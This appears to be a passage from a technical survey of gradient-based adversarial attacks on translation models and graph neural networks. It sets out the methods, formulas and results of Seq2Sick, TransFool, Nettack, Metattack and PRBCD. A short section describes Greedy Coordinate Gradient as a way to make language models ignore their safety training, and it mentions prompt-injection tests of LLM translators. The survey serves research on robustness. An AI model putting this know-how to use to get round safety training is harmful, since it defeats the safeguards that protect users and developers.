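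A targeted attack replaces a word in the translation with one the attacker has chosen, by lowering the loss for the new word. In one example, the German source described a man as a violin maker and "Psychotherapeut". The system originally translated this poorly, as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". After the attack changed the German word to "Psy6hothearpeiut", the translation became "a brick maker and a psychopath". The edit achieved its goal, but it also changed "wizard" to "brick", even though the German word for violin maker was unchanged.

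The attack's success depends heavily on the target word. The systems had English vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words, most of them very unlikely in any given sentence, so Ebrahimi and colleagues chose targets by their rank in the system's own predictions. The easiest target was the second most likely word at that point in the translation. When they used the hundredth most likely word instead, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attack had to change "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which is too garbled to pass for a typing error.

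These experiments used greedy decoding, in which the translator always picks the most likely next word. Translation systems often use beam search instead, keeping several candidate translations until the end. Gradients can't pass through beam search's selection step unless the designers build it into the model, so an attacker who computes gradients for greedy decoding is attacking a slightly different system from the one in use.

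### Flip scores for whole words

Many translation systems read words, or pieces of words called tokens, rather than letters. Each token has an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the system learns in training. The flip score carries over to embeddings. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, the estimated effect of replacing word a with word b is

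score(a → b) = g · (e(b) − e(a))

where e(a) and e(b) are the two embeddings. The score is high if the move from the old word to the new one points the same way as the gradient.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used a variant that compares only the directions of the two vectors. At each position, they used a language model, which predicts missing words from their context, to find the ten most likely words, then chose the one whose direction best matched the gradient. This takes less computation than searching the whole vocabulary and makes the new word more likely to fit the sentence. They used the altered sentences mainly to train a more robust translator.

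### Seq2Sick

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) search the space of embeddings instead of ranking single replacements. The simplest version would run an ordinary gradient attack on the embeddings, as if they were pixels, and then replace each result with the nearest real word. They tried this on a news summariser, to make it output chosen keywords, and it failed on all 100 texts. The attack found embeddings that worked but matched no word, and the nearest real words were too far away to have the same effect.

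Seq2Sick therefore returns to real words at every step, which it calls projection. If xᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i, δᵢ is the change to it and W is the set of embeddings of all real words, the attacker solves

minimise L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₂ + λ₂ Σᵢ min{‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖₂ : w ∈ W}

subject to xᵢ + δᵢ ∈ W for every i

The first term, L, is the loss for the attacker's goal. The last term measures the distance to the nearest real word. It is zero when every position holds a real word, so it affects only the steps between projections, when it keeps the search out of regions with few words.

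The middle term, called group lasso, limits how many words change. It adds up the lengths of the changes without squaring them, so changing one word by a length of 3 gets the same penalty, 3, as changing three words by a length of 1 each. Under the usual squared ℓ2 penalty, the single change would get 9 and the three smaller ones a total of 3, so the search would spread small changes over the whole sentence. The search applies group lasso through a step that shortens every change by the same amount and sets any change shorter than that to zero. If the amount is 0.4, changes of length 0.3, 0.2 and 1.5 become 0, 0 and 1.1, so only one of the three words still changes.

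Seq2Sick has two goals. The first is a translation that differs from the original one at every position. Its loss is

Σₜ max( zₜ(sₜ) − max{zₜ(y) : y ≠ sₜ}, −ε )

where sₜ is the original translation's word at position t and zₜ(y) is the logit of word y there. This is the margin loss of Show-and-Fool turned around, with ε as the lead that some other word needs over the original one. The second goal is a translation that contains certain keywords anywhere. For this, Seq2Sick uses the same loss as Show-and-Fool's keyword attack, including the gate that stops two keywords from competing for one position.

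Cheng, Yi and colleagues tested both goals on a system that translates English into German, with 500 picture descriptions that averaged 11.5 words. The system was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it read whole words. They drew the keywords at random from German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The last column of the table compares the altered English sentence with the original one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

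| Goal | Success | Words changed | BLEU of the altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

The attack changed few words, but the sentences were short. It had to change about 16% of the words to get one keyword into the translation and 46% to get three, which left a sentence that had little in common with the original.

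"Different at every position" is also a weak result because the new translation can keep words from the original one. In one example, the system translated "A child is splashing in the water" as "Ein Kind im Wasser". After the attack, it produced a longer sentence with "Wasser" ("water") in fifth place instead of fourth, and this counted as a complete difference.

A more serious problem with the keyword results is that the attack can succeed by adding a word whose correct translation is the keyword. In another example, the target was "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), and the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes", which makes "Hund" a correct translation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, ran Seq2Sick with one keyword on a newer English–Chinese system. It succeeded on 59% of sentences, but in 44% of those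 successes the attack had put a dictionary translation of the keyword into the source.

The success rate also depends on the type of translation model. When Cheng, Yi and colleagues attacked a transformer that reads pieces of words, the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower than on the LSTM. Transformers soon became the standard design for translation, and researchers tested the later attacks mostly on them.

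### TransFool

Seq2Sick measures how close two words are in the translator's own embeddings, which are a poor guide to whether the words have similar meanings. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, used the embeddings of a language model instead. They trained a small network layer that converts the translator's embeddings into the language model's, so that the gradient could pass through both. The attacker minimises

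L_adv + α · L_sim + β · L_lm

L_adv is the average log-probability of the words in the correct translation, so lowering it makes that translation less likely. L_sim is the average difference in direction between the language model's embeddings of each original token and its replacement. The difference is zero for an unchanged token, so this term also penalizes changing many tokens. L_lm is the language model's loss on the altered sentence, which is high for ungrammatical text.

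In each round, TransFool moves the embeddings of all the tokens slightly down the gradient of this sum. It then finds the real token closest to each embedding, which for most positions is still the original one. It restarts from these real tokens only if they form a sentence it has not tried before. Otherwise it continues from the moved embeddings so that the small steps add up, because going back to real tokens every time could keep producing the same sentence. The attack stops when the BLEU score of the translation has fallen to 40% of its original value, or after 500 rounds.

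One sentence began "The most eager is Oregon" and continued with the state enlisting 5,000 drivers for an experiment. TransFool's only change was to replace "Oregon" with "Quebec". A good French translation would have changed only the name, but the translator left out "the most eager" and wrote that Quebec was part of the experiment and had 5,000 drivers.

TransFool counts an attack as successful if the translation's BLEU score, measured against the correct translation of the original sentence, falls by more than half. This criterion is imperfect because even a perfect translation of the altered sentence scores lower. If the attack changes a word to "Quebec", for example, "Québec" is the right translation but doesn't match the reference.

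Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard checked for this by translating the French output back into English with a second system. On a learned measure of similarity, original sentences scored 0.81 against their round-trip versions and altered sentences scored 0.73. The attack therefore seems to cause real translation errors, although some of the drop may come from the second system, which also had to translate unusual sentences. The gap is much smaller than the fall in BLEU, which averaged 57% for the same translator.

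### The relaxed-distribution attack

TransFool has to keep switching between embeddings and real tokens. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* by searching for probabilities instead of words. They gave each position in the sentence a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A position might start with nearly all its probability on "group" and gradually shift some of it to "players". Probabilities can change by small amounts, such as 1%, so an ordinary gradient method can adjust them.

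The translator still needs an embedding at each position, and the attack gives it a weighted average. If "group" has a weight of 0.9 and "players" 0.1, the input is 0.9 times the embedding of "group" plus 0.1 times the embedding of "players". Such a mixture matches no real word, so a translator might respond to it quite differently from how it responds to either word. The attack reduces this problem with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. If Pᵥ is the score of token v at a position, the weight of that token is

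exp((Pᵥ + gᵥ)/τ) / Σᵤ exp((Pᵤ + gᵤ)/τ)

where each g is a fresh random number and τ is a setting called the temperature. The random numbers make different tokens come out on top in different draws, and the likelier tokens do so more often. A low temperature puts almost all the weight on the winner, so the mixture is close to a real word. The formula remains smooth, so the gradient can pass through it to the scores.

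The objective combines the translator's loss with a similarity term from a language model. This term considers each token's context and gives rare tokens more weight. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack draws 100 complete sentences from the probabilities, translates them, and keeps the one with the lowest BLEU score.

In one example, the attack changed "group" to "Players" in a sentence about the "Migration and Integration working group". The translator had put the original name into German, but it left the whole altered name in English, including the unchanged words.

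Both attacks were tested on Marian, a family of translation models that each handle one language pair, and on mBART50, a single model for 50 languages. The table shows the success rate, with the percentage of tokens changed in brackets:

| Attack and translator | English–French | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool, Marian | 69.4 (13.9) | 69.5 (13.6) | 73.8 (11.8) |
| TransFool, mBART50 | 60.7 (10.6) | 62.9 (11.1) | 57.5 (7.8) |
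| Relaxed, Marian | 71.8 (12.2) | 72.6 (12.9) | – |
| Relaxed, mBART50 | 65.2 (8.9) | 66.5 (9.5) | – |

The two attacks were tested on different sentences, so the small differences in their results don't show which is stronger. Both did much better than a version of Seq2Sick adapted to the same goal, which succeeded on 24% to 37% of sentences. The relaxed attack was also the fastest, taking about 8 seconds per sentence on one Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 26 for TransFool and 39 for Seq2Sick.

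All these rates depend on the threshold. For the relaxed attack, more than 90% of the altered sentences lost over 30% of their BLEU score, but only about 70% lost more than half. A lower BLEU score also gives little information about what went wrong. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) argues that an attack can worsen a translation or insert a keyword without changing the text's overall category, and it makes changing that category the attacker's goal.

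### A stricter test for removing a word

Wu and colleagues also searched for probabilities, but returned to the controlled attack, in which one word's translation has to disappear. An attacker could achieve this by deleting the word from the source, so their rules forbid changing it. They use a bilingual dictionary to find all the word's possible translations, and an attack succeeds only if none of them appears in the output. Otherwise, an attack could succeed when the translator only switched to a synonym.

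TWGA lowers the logits of all these translations at every step of the output until another word has the highest logit. Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, keep the altered sentence fluent. TWGA then samples up to 100 sentences from the probabilities, stopping when one succeeds.

On English–Chinese news, TWGA removed a chosen word's translation by changing only the words around it, succeeding in 82.8% of cases on an LSTM and 72.9% on a transformer. The changes equalled about 12% of the sentence's length. Under the same rules, Seq2Sick with its goal reversed succeeded in 57.7% of cases on the LSTM and 47.2% on the transformer. On a larger set of 53,834 cases from web text, TWGA's success rate on the transformer fell to 57.9%.

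### Translation by large language models

Many people now translate with general-purpose large language models. In principle, the same attacks apply to any of these models whose weights are public. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for getting language models to ignore their safety training, already uses flip scores on them. It collects the best-scoring replacements at every position, tests a random batch of them on the model, and keeps the one that lowers the attacker's loss most.

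There seem to be few, if any, white-box tests of large language models as translators. Most of the recent work changes other parts of the input and doesn't depend on gradients. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) tests whether systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 still translate a text written to divert them to another task. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) puts errors into the translation instructions. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) alters the background information that some systems look up before they translate, for example by replacing a meaning with its opposite. These tests show how systems handle particular kinds of bad input, but they don't search for the small change to a sentence that most damages its translation.

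The closest recent work is *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026). They wanted harder test sentences because the best translators now get nearly identical scores on standard tests. Their gradients come from Sentinel, a separate model that predicts from a source text how good its translation will be. At each step, the method takes about 50 versions of the text and uses flip scores to propose 64 replacements for each, or about 3,200 in total. It keeps mainly those with the best combined score for difficulty and grammar.

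The experiment started from 200 English texts, and three models translated the resulting texts into five languages. The more effective of two versions of the method lowered the average quality score from 0.93 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is best. Asking a language model to write difficult texts lowered it only to 0.86.

This result doesn't measure robustness to small changes, because the method doesn't require the changed text to keep its original meaning. For example, the method turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report into one about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market. It also did not use the translators' own gradients. Kalikman and colleagues point out that a translator joined to an automatic quality measure could replace Sentinel, as long as gradients can pass through both. That would make the method a white-box attack on the translator, but the search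 would still need a limit on how far the text may change.

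## How can adding or removing a few links mislead a graph model?

An attacker can change the link between two nodes in only one way, by adding it if it is missing or removing it if it is there, whereas each word in a sentence has thousands of possible replacements. The difficulty is choosing which pair of nodes to change. Cora, a standard test graph of 2,708 scientific papers linked by 5,429 citations, has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could connect or disconnect.

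### Message passing

Each paper in Cora has a list of features that record which words it uses, and the model has to work out the paper's topic. Citations help because papers mostly cite others on the same topic. A graph neural network combines the words and the citations through message passing. In each round, every node collects its neighbours' current vectors, combines them with its own, and computes a new vector from the result. Most of the attacks below target the graph convolutional network, or GCN, in which one round is

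h′ᵥ = σ( Σᵤ hᵤW / √(dᵤdᵥ) )

The sum runs over node v itself and its neighbours, hᵤ is the current vector of node u, and dᵤ is that node's number of links plus one. The trained weights W are the same for every node. The function σ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. A typical GCN runs two rounds, with softmax in place of σ in the second, so a node's label depends on every node within two links of it.

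Adding one link can change a node's label, even in a toy model with no weights. Suppose each node has a single number, and the model labels a node by the sign of the average over the node and its neighbours. A node with a value of 0.2 has two neighbours, with values of 0.5 and −0.1. The average is 0.6/3 = +0.2, so the label is positive. The attacker then links the node to one with a value of −1.4. The sum falls to −0.8 and the average over four values is −0.2, so the label becomes negative, although every node still has its original value.

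The label of a node with many neighbours is harder to flip. If 21 values average +0.2, their sum is 4.2. The same new link lowers the sum to 2.8 and the average to about +0.13, so the label stays positive. The attacker would need four such links to make the average negative.

The effect can also spread to nodes whose links the attacker did not edit. In a second round of averaging, the first node passes on −0.2 instead of +0.2. Suppose one of its neighbours has a value of 0.1 after the first round, and that neighbour's only other neighbour has −0.2. The attack changes its second average from (0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about +0.03, to (0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = −0.1, so its label flips too.

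### Attacking a node through its neighbours

When Daniel Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Stephan Günnemann introduced Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, no one had tested whether message passing makes models more or less robust. They pointed out that a label that depends on many nodes could be harder to change, but that a change to one node could also mislead the model about many others. They distinguish the target, whose label the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose links and features the attacker can edit. In a direct attack the attacker edits the target itself, while in an influencer attack the attacker can edit only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts on a social network to change how a model classifies an account that the fraudster does not control.

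The distinction between evasion and poisoning is also less clear for graphs. An image classifier normally trains on one set of photographs and then labels new ones. In most graph experiments, the model trains on the whole of a single graph, including the links and features of the nodes it will later label. Only the labels of those nodes are missing, a setup called transductive learning. In the usual version of the Cora test, the model gets the topics of 140 papers and has to infer the rest.

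An attacker who adds a link to a test node before training therefore also changes the training data, so the edit is a poisoning attack. If the owner has already trained the model and keeps its weights, the same edit is an evasion attack. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann thought evasion unrealistic in this setting because the owner has to train on the altered graph. That holds for a fixed citation graph with one round of labelling, but a fraud detector that trains once a month and checks new payments every minute would face evasion attacks between training runs.

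### A gradient for every pair of nodes

A missing link is not part of the model's calculation, so it seems to have no gradient. Dai and colleagues solved this by giving every pair of nodes a coefficient α, which is 1 if a link joins them and 0 if not, and multiplying each message by it. This leaves the output unchanged, because a message multiplied by 0 adds nothing. Backpropagation then gives a derivative ∂L/∂α for every pair, linked or not.

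A positive derivative means that adding the link should raise the loss, and a negative one means that removing it should. The white-box attack GradArgmax makes the permitted edit whose derivative is largest in absolute value. Like the flip score for letters, it assumes that the derivative stays constant between 0 and 1.

Dai and colleagues tested GradArgmax as an evasion attack on GCNs. The attacker could delete only one link, no more than two steps from the target node. Three of the graphs were citation networks. The fourth, Finance, recorded a day's transactions at an online retailer, and the model had to find the abnormal ones. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent. For the last column, Dai and colleagues tried every permitted deletion and used the most damaging one:

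| Graph | Nodes | No attack | Random deletion | GradArgmax | Best deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| Finance | 2,382,980 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.2 |

Using the gradient to choose which link to delete did more than 90% of the maximum damage possible with one deletion on the citation networks, and about two thirds on Finance. One deletion is a small change to the graph but can be a large one for a node, since a paper in Citeseer has fewer than three links on average. Allowing two edits would have reduced accuracy to 60% or less, but Dai and colleagues stopped at one because further deletions might change the right answer.

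The gradient worked much less well when the model had to label a whole graph. A network called structure2vec was trained to classify random graphs by whether they had one, two or three separate pieces. A simple program can count the pieces, so Dai and colleagues could reject any edit that changed the right answer. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, with five rounds of message passing, GradArgmax lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 75.5%. A genetic algorithm that used only the model's confidence scores lowered it to 42.5%. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, with four rounds, GradArgmax lowered accuracy slightly less than random edits did.

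Dai and colleagues suggest that the last step of structure2vec makes the gradient uninformative. This step pools the vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the graph, so backpropagation sends the same signal to every node and most pairs of nodes get similar derivatives. An attacker with full access to the model who relies on a single such gradient can therefore do worse than an attacker without full access.

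### Nettack

Nettack avoids the gradient's errors by computing the exact effect of each link change, but on a simpler model. Its surrogate is a two-round GCN without the function σ between the rounds. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the output is

softmax(Â²XW)

where X holds the features of all the nodes, and  is the table of links with each entry divided by √(dᵤdᵥ), as in the GCN formula. The attack runs as follows:

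1. Train the surrogate on the original graph.
2. For every permitted change to a link or a feature, compute how far the target's highest-scoring wrong class would be ahead of its original class.
3. Make the change that gives the largest lead, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attacker may not noticeably alter the distribution of link counts in the graph or give a paper a word that rarely appears with its other words.

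Without the simplification, the attacker would have to run the full model once for each candidate change. In the surrogate, changing one link alters few entries of Â², and a short formula updates each of them. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann compared the exact effects of these changes with the gradient's predictions and found that the predictions were often poor and, for some links, had the wrong sign.

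They tested Nettack on Citeseer, on a different version of Cora called Cora-ML, and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. For each of five random splits of the data, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly. Ten of these were the clearest cases, ten were the closest calls, and the rest were random. The attacker could make two more changes than the target had links. After each attack, they trained a new GCN on the altered graph, so these are poisoning results. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN classified correctly:

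| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random links to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Gradient sign method | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nettack, through five neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |

The direct attack almost always succeeded, even though the attacker never had access to the final GCN. Influencer attacks were much weaker. On PolBlogs, the gradient sign method did less damage than adding random links to nodes in other classes, which supports computing exact effects there.

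Nettack succeeds partly because its budget grows with the number of links a node has. The attacker can make five changes to a paper with three citations, and so give it more false links than it had real ones. Four links were enough to flip the label of the toy node with 20 neighbours, but this budget would allow 22. This helps explain why nodes with more than 100 links were almost as vulnerable as the others. The GCN classified all of these nodes correctly before the attack and 5% afterwards, compared with 87.8% and 0.3% for nodes with one to five links.

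The attacker can also work with only part of the graph. When Nettack had access to only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to the target, a direct attack still did considerable damage, but influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph. Researchers still use Nettack for comparison, for example in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

### Metattack

Nettack attacks one node at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack, now known as Metattack, that aims to lower a model's accuracy on the whole graph by poisoning the graph before training. It treats the links as settings of the training process and calculates how changing each one would affect the trained model.

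A link affects the final output in two ways. Messages pass along it when the model labels a node, and they also pass along it during training, so it affects the weights. If A is the table of links, θ the weights at the end of training, and L the loss of the trained model, then

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ) · (dθ/dA)

The first term captures how the links affect the messages, and the second captures how they affect training. To compute the second term, Metattack trains a surrogate for 100 steps, stores every step, and backpropagates through them all to the links. It then makes the highest-scoring permitted edit, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until it has used up its edit budget.

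The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their true labels. So Metattack first trains a model on the known labels, uses it to predict the others, and treats the predictions as correct.

Zügner and Günnemann allowed changes to 5% of the links, or 399 of the 7,981 in Cora-ML. They compared Metattack with a random attack called DICE, which knows all the true labels, deletes links within classes and adds links between them. They also ran a first-order version that leaves out the second term of the formula. These are the error rates in per cent of GCNs trained on the altered graphs:

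| Graph | No attack | DICE | First-order version | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 22.5 |

The attack had almost no effect without the training term, but with it, the GCN on Citeseer became less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the links. About four fifths of the attack's changes to Cora-ML added links, mostly between papers on different topics.

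Another test shows that the damage happens during training. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML by changing 25% of its links, then tested models trained on the clean and poisoned graphs on the opposite graph. The model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The model trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. The same changes would have had little effect as an evasion attack, so poisoning and evasion results are not interchangeable, even when the attacker makes the same kind of edit.

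Metattack, like Nettack, is a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the data but not the target model. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also classes Metattack as grey-box, and notes that the attack is more powerful because its surrogate model is very similar to the GCNs it usually attacks.

### Are links or features the better target?

Changing links seems to be more effective than changing features, though the comparison depends on how the attacker counts changes. In tests on Nettack's surrogate, changing only links moved the target's score much further than changing only features. Changing both worked best and needed about three changes to cause a mistake. Links probably have more effect because a feature edit adds or removes one word, while a new link brings in all the words of another paper.

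The results for Metattack were slightly different. With a budget of 10% on Citeseer, editing links alone raised the GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 38.6%, while editing both links and features raised it to 37.2%. An ideal search would never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the features, so the small drop must come from the greedy search or from chance variation between runs. Zügner and Günnemann attribute it to counting both kinds of edit equally against the budget, although they expect a change to a link to have more effect. There is no obvious way to compare changing a word with changing a citation, so an attack that does both needs an explicit rule for weighing them.

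### Projected gradient descent on links

Nettack and Metattack make one edit at a time and never undo it. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead adapts projected gradient descent (PGD) to search over all the links at once. It gives every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, the probability of changing whether they are linked. If two nodes have no link and s is 0.75, the model treats them as joined by a link of strength 0.75. If they already have a link, its strength falls to 0.25. The attack can then take small steps along the gradient, as it did with pixel values.

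After each step, the attack subtracts the same amount from all the numbers and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, so that their total doesn't exceed the budget of permitted changes. For example, suppose the budget is two changes and a step leaves four pairs with 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, a total of 2.6. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15, which add up to 2.

A link in a real graph is either present or absent, so after 200 steps the attack uses the probabilities to draw 20 random sets of changes and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget. The relaxed-distribution attack on translation systems similarly ends by sampling whole sentences from its probabilities.

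The main version is a white-box evasion attack, because it computes gradients through the target GCN with its weights fixed. Xu and colleagues let it change 5% of the links in Cora and Citeseer. They tried two losses, cross-entropy and a margin like that of Carlini and Wagner, and also ran a greedy attack that made one edit at a time on the same fixed model. The table gives error rates in per cent:

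| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, margin | 27.8 | 37.1 |

These results show that gradient methods can work well on discrete data, despite the Nettack paper's argument that they are poorly suited to it. They can do so if the attack takes many small steps and converts the result to whole links only at the end, much as PGD succeeds on images where a single gradient step fails. Metattack's lower score here is not a fair measure of its strength, because it computes its changes for a model that will train on them.

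Changing more links did more damage, but with less effect per link. On Cora, the cross-entropy attack added about 10 percentage points to the error rate when it changed 5% of the links, and about 22 when it changed 20%.

Xu and colleagues also designed a version for models that are retrained after the attack. It alternates between training the weights on the altered graph and altering the graph to attack the new weights. Its error rates were close to Metattack's, at 30.8% versus 29.6% on Cora and, at best, 39.6% versus 39.7% on Citeseer. They warn that the alternating process may itself produce poor weights, which would raise the error rates.

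The attack in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* is grey-box because the attacker lacks the target model's parameters and runs PGD on a surrogate instead.

### Attacks on large graphs

If an attack stores a value for every pair of nodes, the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that such an attack needs about 20 gigabytes on Pubmed, which has fewer than 20,000 nodes. A graph of 169,000 nodes has about 14 billion pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 57 gigabytes before the attack computed any gradients.

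Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), a white-box evasion attack, considers only a random sample of node pairs at a time. It takes a PGD step on the sample and projects the result back to the budget. It then keeps the pairs with higher probabilities and replaces the rest with new random pairs. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and refines the ones it has. The search's memory use depends on the sample size, not on the total number of pairs. PRBCD never examines most of the possible links in a large graph, but on small graphs it did about as much damage as full PGD.

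Geisler and colleagues also found that the usual loss functions waste much of the attack's budget. An attack on an image has only one label to change, but a global attack on a graph must divide one budget among all the nodes. Let m be the highest wrong logit minus the right one, so that m is negative when the model is correct. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the right logit has a magnitude of about 0.99 at m = 5, where the node is already badly misclassified, but only 0.48 at m = −0.1, where a small push would cause a new mistake. The attack therefore directs much of its effort at nodes that are already misclassified, which can raise the loss without lowering accuracy.

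The Carlini–Wagner margin ignores nodes that the model already gets wrong, but it doesn't favour the easy targets among the rest, so the attack may use its budget on nodes that it cannot flip. Geisler and colleagues replaced both losses with tanh(m), whose slope is about 0.99 at m = −0.1 and only 0.0002 at m = −5 or m = 5. The search therefore concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary and largely ignores those that the model gets right or wrong by a wide margin. They report that better losses could double the strength of the attack.

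With these methods, Geisler and colleagues ran global attacks on graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes. They also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million, using a GNN designed for that scale.

Later papers have used PRBCD as a standard test. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) ran it on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 papers, and *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) ran it on Cora. Both attacked ordinary GCNs, with these accuracies in per cent:

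| Graph | No attack | 1% of links | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.9 | 63.1 | 48.9 | 41.8 | – |
| Cora | 77.9 | – | 70.5 | 66.0 | 56.1 |

With a budget of 5%, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 23 percentage points on ogbn-arxiv and about 7 on Cora. The tests used different training settings, so they don't prove that large graphs are more fragile, but they don't suggest that size protects a model either. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) also ran PRBCD on ogbn-arxiv to test whether a proposed defence would withstand an attack adapted to it.

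### Graph transformers

In a GCN, information travels one link per round. A graph transformer can let every node draw on every other node at once, and learned attention weights determine how much each one contributes. Attention alone doesn't take the links into account, so most designs add positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph.

These encodings make gradient-based attacks harder. Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned vector for each node based on its number of links, and a learned attention adjustment for each pair of nodes based on the number of steps between them. It has a vector for three links and another for four, but none for 3.4. PGD and PRBCD rely on links of fractional strength, so they cannot compute a useful gradient through this lookup.

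In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), Foth, Gosch and colleagues built smooth versions of five graph transformers for the attack to use. Each version had to give the same output as the original on any real graph, change continuously between real graphs, and need little extra time or memory. For example, for a Graphormer node with 3.4 links, they mixed 60% of the vector for three links with 40% of the vector for four.

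An unlikely link should not count as a full shortcut when measuring distances, so Foth and colleagues give a link of strength a the length 1/a before finding the shortest path. Suppose two nodes are five steps apart and the attacker considers linking them directly. At a strength of 0.1, the new link has a length of 10, so the shortest path is still 5. At 0.25, its length is 4, so it becomes the shortest path. At full strength, its length is 1, like any real link.

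The other four models needed their own adjustments:

- SAN takes its encodings from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links.
- GRIT uses the probabilities that a random walk from one node reaches another.
- GPS combines message passing with attention over the whole graph.
- Polynormer has no positional encodings, but it applies attention between neighbours before attention over the whole graph.

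Foth and colleagues then ran untargeted white-box evasion attacks on all five. They altered links in one dataset for labelling nodes and another for labelling whole graphs. On two datasets for detecting fake news, they used node injection, in which the attacker connects extra nodes to a graph. For each budget they reported the strongest of nine attacks, so a model was less likely to look robust just because one attack was badly suited to it.

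On the fake-news datasets, node injection that affected only 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. The transformers sometimes did worse than older message-passing networks, so access to the whole graph did not alone make their predictions stable. But results varied between models and tasks, and training on these attacks made the transformers substantially more robust.

Foth and colleagues tested models built for particular tasks. Their results do not show how an attack would affect a graph foundation model, which developers pretrain on many graphs so it can work on new ones. Pretraining could change how much the model relies on any one link. An attacker would still need a smooth version of every component that accepts only whole links.

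## What do the attacks share, and is one task harder to attack than another?

Attacks on graphs look for the same thing as attacks on photographs and sentences: an input within the budget that makes the output wrong. To attack another task, the attacker keeps this problem and replaces its parts:

| Task | Input | Permitted change | Output | Attack loss | Return to a valid input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
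| Image classification | Pixel values | Small changes everywhere, or large ones to a few pixels | One label | Cross-entropy or logit margin | Clip each value, or use tanh |
| Object detection | Pixel values or a printed surface | Small changes everywhere, or any change inside a patch | Boxes with classes and scores | Class margins or object scores over many boxes | Clip to valid colours and, for prints, penalise unprintable ones |
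| Captioning | Pixel values | Usually small changes everywhere | A sentence | Margin or log-probability, summed over words | Clip each value, or use tanh |
| Translation | Letters, words or tokens | A few edits | A sentence | Loss of the correct translation, or margins for chosen words | Pick real letters or words by ranking, projection or sampling |
| Graph learning | Links and node features | A few additions and removals | Labels for nodes or whole graphs | Margin for one node, or a loss summed over many | Pick whole edits by ranking or sampling |

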